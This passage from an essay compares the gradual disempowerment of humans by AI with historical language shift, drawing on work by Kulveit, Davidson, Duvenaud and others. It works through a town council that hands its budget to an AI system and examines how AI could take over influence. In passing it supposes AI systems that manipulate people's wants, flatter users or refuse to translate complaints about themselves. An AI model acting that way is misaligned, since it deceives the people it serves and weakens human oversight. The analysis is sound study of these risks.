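Rich democracies spend heavily on pensioners and children, who do little paid work. But pensioners vote, and most workers have parents or children and expect to retire themselves, so nobody knows whether this support would survive in a country where hardly anyone worked. Losing work therefore threatens people's influence more than losing a language does. It need not threaten their culture as much, since people in a town without jobs could still speak Gaelic and might have more time for it.

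### A newcomer with owners

Unlike a language, AI systems can act, for example by cutting their prices to win customers or refusing to translate complaints about themselves. The companies that own them want revenue, users and often less regulation. *Post-AGI economics as if nothing ever happens* (Kulveit, 2026) compares people dealing with far more capable AI to a five-year-old with her parents, who can usually change what she wants, often just by pointing out consequences or showing her something new. AI systems might similarly change what adults want, and not necessarily for the adults' benefit.

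Unlike a language, an AI system can have aims, although languages have had powerful promoters, such as the French school system. Whether this difference makes AI more worrying depends on who sets the aims and who can change them. The owners of an AI system can give it better aims, or a government can make them do so. A regulator can also order a company to let customers take their records elsewhere, whereas English has no owner who could be ordered to protect Gaelic. At present, the difference adds to the worry about handing roles to AI, because a few companies supply the most capable systems and most users cannot inspect them.

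### Years instead of generations

Fluent Spanish lasted about three generations in the Mexican-American families of Southern California, whereas OpenAI's lawyers and recruiters went from hardly using Codex to producing most of their AI-generated text with it in about four months. Elections, school curricula and laws usually take longer than four months to change. Duvenaud describes a race in which people lose influence while society gets better at coordinating, partly because of AI. The result may depend on whether people learn to coordinate while they still have enough influence to shape what is agreed.

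A fast change is easier to notice than one that takes sixty years, and more of the people who saw it begin can still do the work. If careers last 40 years and staff of all ages leave at once, seven eighths of them are still of working age after five years, and half after twenty. Speed makes handover to AI more worrying where a decision is hard to reverse, and less worrying where an employer could rehire people.

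### Nobody left outside

When the fishing villages of East Sutherland gave up Gaelic, people in the Hebrides still spoke it. Kulveit and colleagues expect disempowerment by AI to be global. In that case, no society would still have humans in the roles handed over to AI, so none could send teachers to the others or show them that humans could fill those roles.

The philosopher Petr Jedlička thinks such an even, worldwide process is unlikely. In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), he objects that gradual scenarios include feedback that speeds the process up but leave out feedback that slows it down, such as people's resistance. He cites the English textile workers who broke machines in 1811 and 1812, and the Hollywood writers who went on strike in 2023, partly to demand rules on AI. He also expects Europe, China and the United States to take different paths, partly because Europe has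 stronger protections for workers and the Chinese Communist Party can control both how companies use AI and what people hear about it.

Jedlička's criticism is partly right. Kulveit and colleagues do discuss protest, but mainly to argue that a state with advanced AI could predict and prevent it. The machine-breakers are an awkward example, though, because Jedlička grants that such revolts often had little lasting effect. Countries may also move towards the same result at different speeds, particularly if each fears falling behind. Uneven adoption makes a permanent worldwide loss less likely, but the AI case remains more worrying than a language shift in one region. Jedlička's alternative is not very reassuring either, since he thinks that merely expecting very advanced AI could cause serious social conflict.

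### Recovering a language and recovering authority

The Miami relearned their language from documents, and no English speaker lost anything. But this did not give them back their lands, which other people now held. Authority is more like land than language in this respect. Anyone can learn bookkeeping from a textbook, but they can take charge of a town's accounts only if whoever controls them gives way.

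However, most delegation leaves legal authority where it was. A hospital that uses AI to read scans still employs doctors and can cancel the contract. This difference matters little while that remains true, but it would matter more than any of the others if institutions kept the legal right to take decisions back and could no longer do so in practice.

### When the newcomer does the job better

German was more useful than Hungarian in Oberwart because of who spoke it, not because it was a better language. AI may be better than people at the work itself, which makes a handover less worrying in one way, since people would get better results. Tom Davidson (2025) goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He considers humans selfish, closed-minded and incompetent, and thinks it could be a grave mistake not to hand control to properly aligned AI, meaning AI that pursues what people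 want.

Better performance also makes a handover harder to refuse. A family that keeps speaking Gaelic harms nobody. But if human surgeons lost 20 patients in every 1,000 operations and AI systems lost ten, a hospital that insisted on human surgeons would let ten more patients die than necessary in every 1,000 operations. Duvenaud expects that people would then regard a human surgeon as irresponsible, like a child who came to work with a parent and was allowed to operate.

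This argument is strongest for tasks with an agreed measure of success. Surgeons and patients both want the patient to survive, but residents of a town disagree about whether to spend money on roads or libraries, and someone has to decide whose wishes count before anyone can say that AI makes better choices. Even where people agree on the goal, they may find it hard to check the result. Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) argue in *Some Simple Economics of AGI* that the cost of automating work is falling faster than the cost of verifying it. People may therefore hand over a task because AI seems to do it better, when checking whether it does is too expensive.

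### Two town councils

Suppose two similar town councils each vote freely for a change that saves money. One switches its meetings and papers from the local language to the national one. The other delegates budgeting to an AI system, which drafts the budget, moves money between services during the year and explains its choices when asked.

In the first town, four elderly councillors who speak the national language badly find it hard to object in debates. They can bring an interpreter, and their grandchildren will be able to object as well as anyone. In the second town, everybody can still object. Residents can protest a library's closure and vote out the councillors responsible. But the new councillors get their budget from the same system. If they restore the library's $400,000, the system forecasts a shortfall elsewhere, and they have no other estimate to compare with it.

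Anyone who reads the national language can follow the first council's budget, and the officers who wrote it can explain it. Suppose the second town's budget has 400 lines and each takes three hours to check properly, or 1,200 hours in all. Twelve finance officers could do this in two and a half weeks, but once the council has cut them to two, it would take 15 weeks, so they check only a sample. The 80,000 Hours profile *Gradual disempowerment* describes a later stage, when officials realise that they do not understand the AI systems behind key services well enough to change what those systems do.

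The council that changed its language can switch back by a majority vote. After 40 years it might have to train people to write the old language, but it would need nobody's permission. The council that handed its officers' work to an AI system can also vote to cancel its contract, but it would then have to spend $800,000 a year on ten officers at $80,000 each. If the AI system costs $100,000 a year, the supplier could charge seven times as much and the council would still save money by staying. The new officers would also need time to learn the job, and the next budget would be due within a year. If the national government gave grants only to towns that used an approved AI system, the council could no longer afford to switch back without the government's agreement.

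*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes a similar outcome, in which people still cast votes and allocate budgets but AI makes the decisions that matter. In Sahoo's simulation, human institutions lose too much capacity to recover within 15 to 20 years, or 25 to 35 years with common safeguards, including formal ways to contest decisions. These estimates depend on the model's assumptions, not on government records. Sahoo proposes that people deliberate on some important decisions even when AI would be faster, because they lose the ability if they do not use it. The second council could do this by keeping four officers instead of two and having them prepare one department's budget unaided each year. This would cost an extra $160,000 a year.

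### When delegation becomes disempowerment

Councils have long left details to their officers, and people trust fund managers with their savings. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) does not count such delegation as disempowerment if people can still change the rules or take the decision back. By its definition, humanity is permanently disempowered only if it has lost meaningful influence over civilisation's long-term course and has no realistic means of restoring it. To have meaningful influence, people need practical ways to shape a system's goals, challenge its decisions and change the arrangement, but they do not need to supervise every action or understand every part of the system.

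Sienicki and Sienicki therefore separate how much influence people have now from how likely they are to avoid losing it for good. The second council has little influence over its budget, but it could regain it as long as it can afford to hire officers and needs no one else's agreement. A council that still wrote its own budget but had signed an unbreakable hundred-year contract with an AI supplier, starting next year, would have influence now but little chance of keeping it.

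The definition is rightly strict, and current uses of AI fall far short of it. But it depends on permanence, which nobody can observe. Thirty years without recovery would not prove that recovery was impossible, and people will disagree about which means of recovery are realistic. By the time the evidence was conclusive, it would be too late to act on it. A more practical test is to track how long it would take to reverse a particular delegation, what that would cost and whose consent it would require, and whether reversal is becoming harder.

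Sienicki and Sienicki also leave open how influence is shared among people. If fifty people kept control of everything, humanity would not have lost all its influence, but nearly everyone would have lost theirs. Much of the disagreement about gradual disempowerment depends on this distinction between humanity as a whole and most of the people in it.

### Can owners and voters keep their power?

Davidson accepts that most people could lose power but doubts that everyone would. If AI systems earn no wages, he argues, all income will go to the owners of capital, who are people. Very capable AI could invest these owners' money for them, and if AI systems did earn wages, governments could tax those wages. He expects wealth to become much more concentrated but to stay in human hands. Douglas lists a version of this objection as the "strategy-stealing assumption", the idea that people can keep pace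 with AI by doing whatever works for AI, much as they might buy an index fund.

People keep their share of the economy only if their investments grow as fast as the economy does. Suppose they own everything at first, and their investments then grow by 10% a year while the economy grows by 20%. After ten years they are 2.6 times as rich but own only 42% of the economy.

Duvenaud gave an example of how people might fall behind. When he spoke, ordinary investors could not buy shares directly in Anthropic or xAI, although nobody had set out to exclude them. The example is weaker now that Anthropic has filed to go public. Such barriers also benefit those allowed to invest, so they support Davidson's prediction of concentrated wealth at least as much as Duvenaud's. Owners also don't have to understand their companies to profit from them. A LessWrong commenter on the original paper agreed that shareholders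 may have little idea what their companies are doing, but argued that companies run by AI could pay them as today's companies do.

Kulveit replies that ownership works only while someone enforces it. His 2026 essay describes a property right as often just a row in a database run by a state or company, backed by the state's monopoly on violence. Davidson asked why this would matter more in future, since property already depends entirely on the state. One answer is that governments today need many owners as workers and taxpayers, so robbing them would also harm the government. If governments no longer needed people's work, owners would have to rely on property law without that added protection.

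The two men also disagree about voters and leaders. Davidson found it hard to see how the presidents of the United States and China, or the heads of the leading AI companies, could lose power if AI were aligned. Kulveit answered that leaders could keep their formal power but lose their real power. The British tax office is called His Majesty's Revenue and Customs, and kings once had a large say over such revenue, but today's king has little. He argued that AI systems serving the state as an institution could leave its human leaders approving whatever the systems proposed. Davidson asked why the leaders would not see this coming and change the systems' goals.

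They also mean different things by "aligned". Kulveit thinks that people could be gradually disempowered even if AI did what its developers want and settled conflicts between their wishes reasonably well. Davidson guesses that everyone losing power despite aligned AI is about a tenth as likely as either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

Davidson has the better argument about the people at the top, who have strong reasons to protect their position and are few enough to coordinate. But a voter who has lost all influence may not care much whether it went to an AI system or to fifty executives. The difference could still matter later, because other people can sometimes force executives to give power back.

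### Can AI warn people in time?

Duvenaud thinks good advice from aligned AI is the biggest reason for hope, but he is not sure it will be enough. People can see a disaster coming and still fail to coordinate, as they did before the First World War. Governments may also refuse to let citizens use AI that would help them organise against the state.

Davidson, making the best case he can against his own view, adds that if people prefer AI that flatters them, companies may stop selling AI that tells them unwelcome truths. He found this argument more convincing than he had expected, but still thinks it unlikely that things will go that far, because AI has to be truthful wherever users can check it, and that honesty might carry over to other subjects. Claude users gave more approval to conversations that might distort their judgement, which is some evidence for the pessimistic version.

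A right to ignore advice may also protect people less than it seems to. *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (2026) analyses how people could lose power to an AI system that only gives advice but pursues a goal other than their power. In this analysis, the system's influence can grow as people use it. For example, a councillor who has followed good advice for ten years might be less able to recognise bad advice in the eleventh, and less willing to reject it.

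Davidson also thinks that much of the work on gradual disempowerment can wait, because people will understand the problem better as it develops and will have better AI to help. Waiting is reasonable for problems that are still hard to define, but it is riskier when it removes the means of recovery, as it would if the second council cut its finance staff first and looked for problems later. Gapun's parents also had decades to respond, but they did not understand what was happening.

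### Histories that fit better

Oil-dependent countries are a better guide than languages to what happens when people lose bargaining power. Political scientists call a country a rentier state if its government depends mainly on revenue from sources such as oil instead of taxes on its people. Kulveit and colleagues note that such a government can act more independently of its citizens and buy the loyalty of the elite and the army.

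Norway has avoided this. It was already a democracy with a well-established tax system when companies found a major oil field there in 1969. It still taxes its people and has saved much of its oil income in a public fund. This suggests that having strong institutions before the money arrives helps. The evidence from other countries is mixed. In a 2011 study, Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo followed countries over many decades and found that relying on oil and minerals did not generally make them less democratic. Even the richest oil states still need people to guard and administer them, so they show what happens when a government needs its citizens less, not when it hardly needs them at all.

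The British aristocracy is a closer parallel for the loss of authority. Before industrialisation, its members owned much of the country's land and dominated Parliament. Duvenaud points out that they had every advantage and could see what was happening, but still mostly missed out on the new wealth. They lost political power over more than a century as more people gained the vote, and a 1911 law ended the House of Lords' veto over most legislation. Many families kept their titles, and some kept their houses. Relative disempowerment by AI might feel similar, since people could stay comfortable and would find it hard to say when they had lost control.

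It is debatable how peaceful this decline was. The Lords accepted the 1911 law only after the government threatened to appoint enough new members to outvote them. A commenter on Davidson's post made a similar objection about monarchs. Charles I of England and Louis XVI of France were beheaded after defying their parliaments, so later British kings had good reason to give way. The commenter thought persuasion also played a part, because the best writers were mostly commoners who argued for giving the people more power, and aristocrats read their books.

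The aristocrats also lost their power to other people, and their descendants could vote, work and run for office like everyone else. In this respect, their decline is no better a guide to a handover to AI than Oberwart's shift from Hungarian to German.
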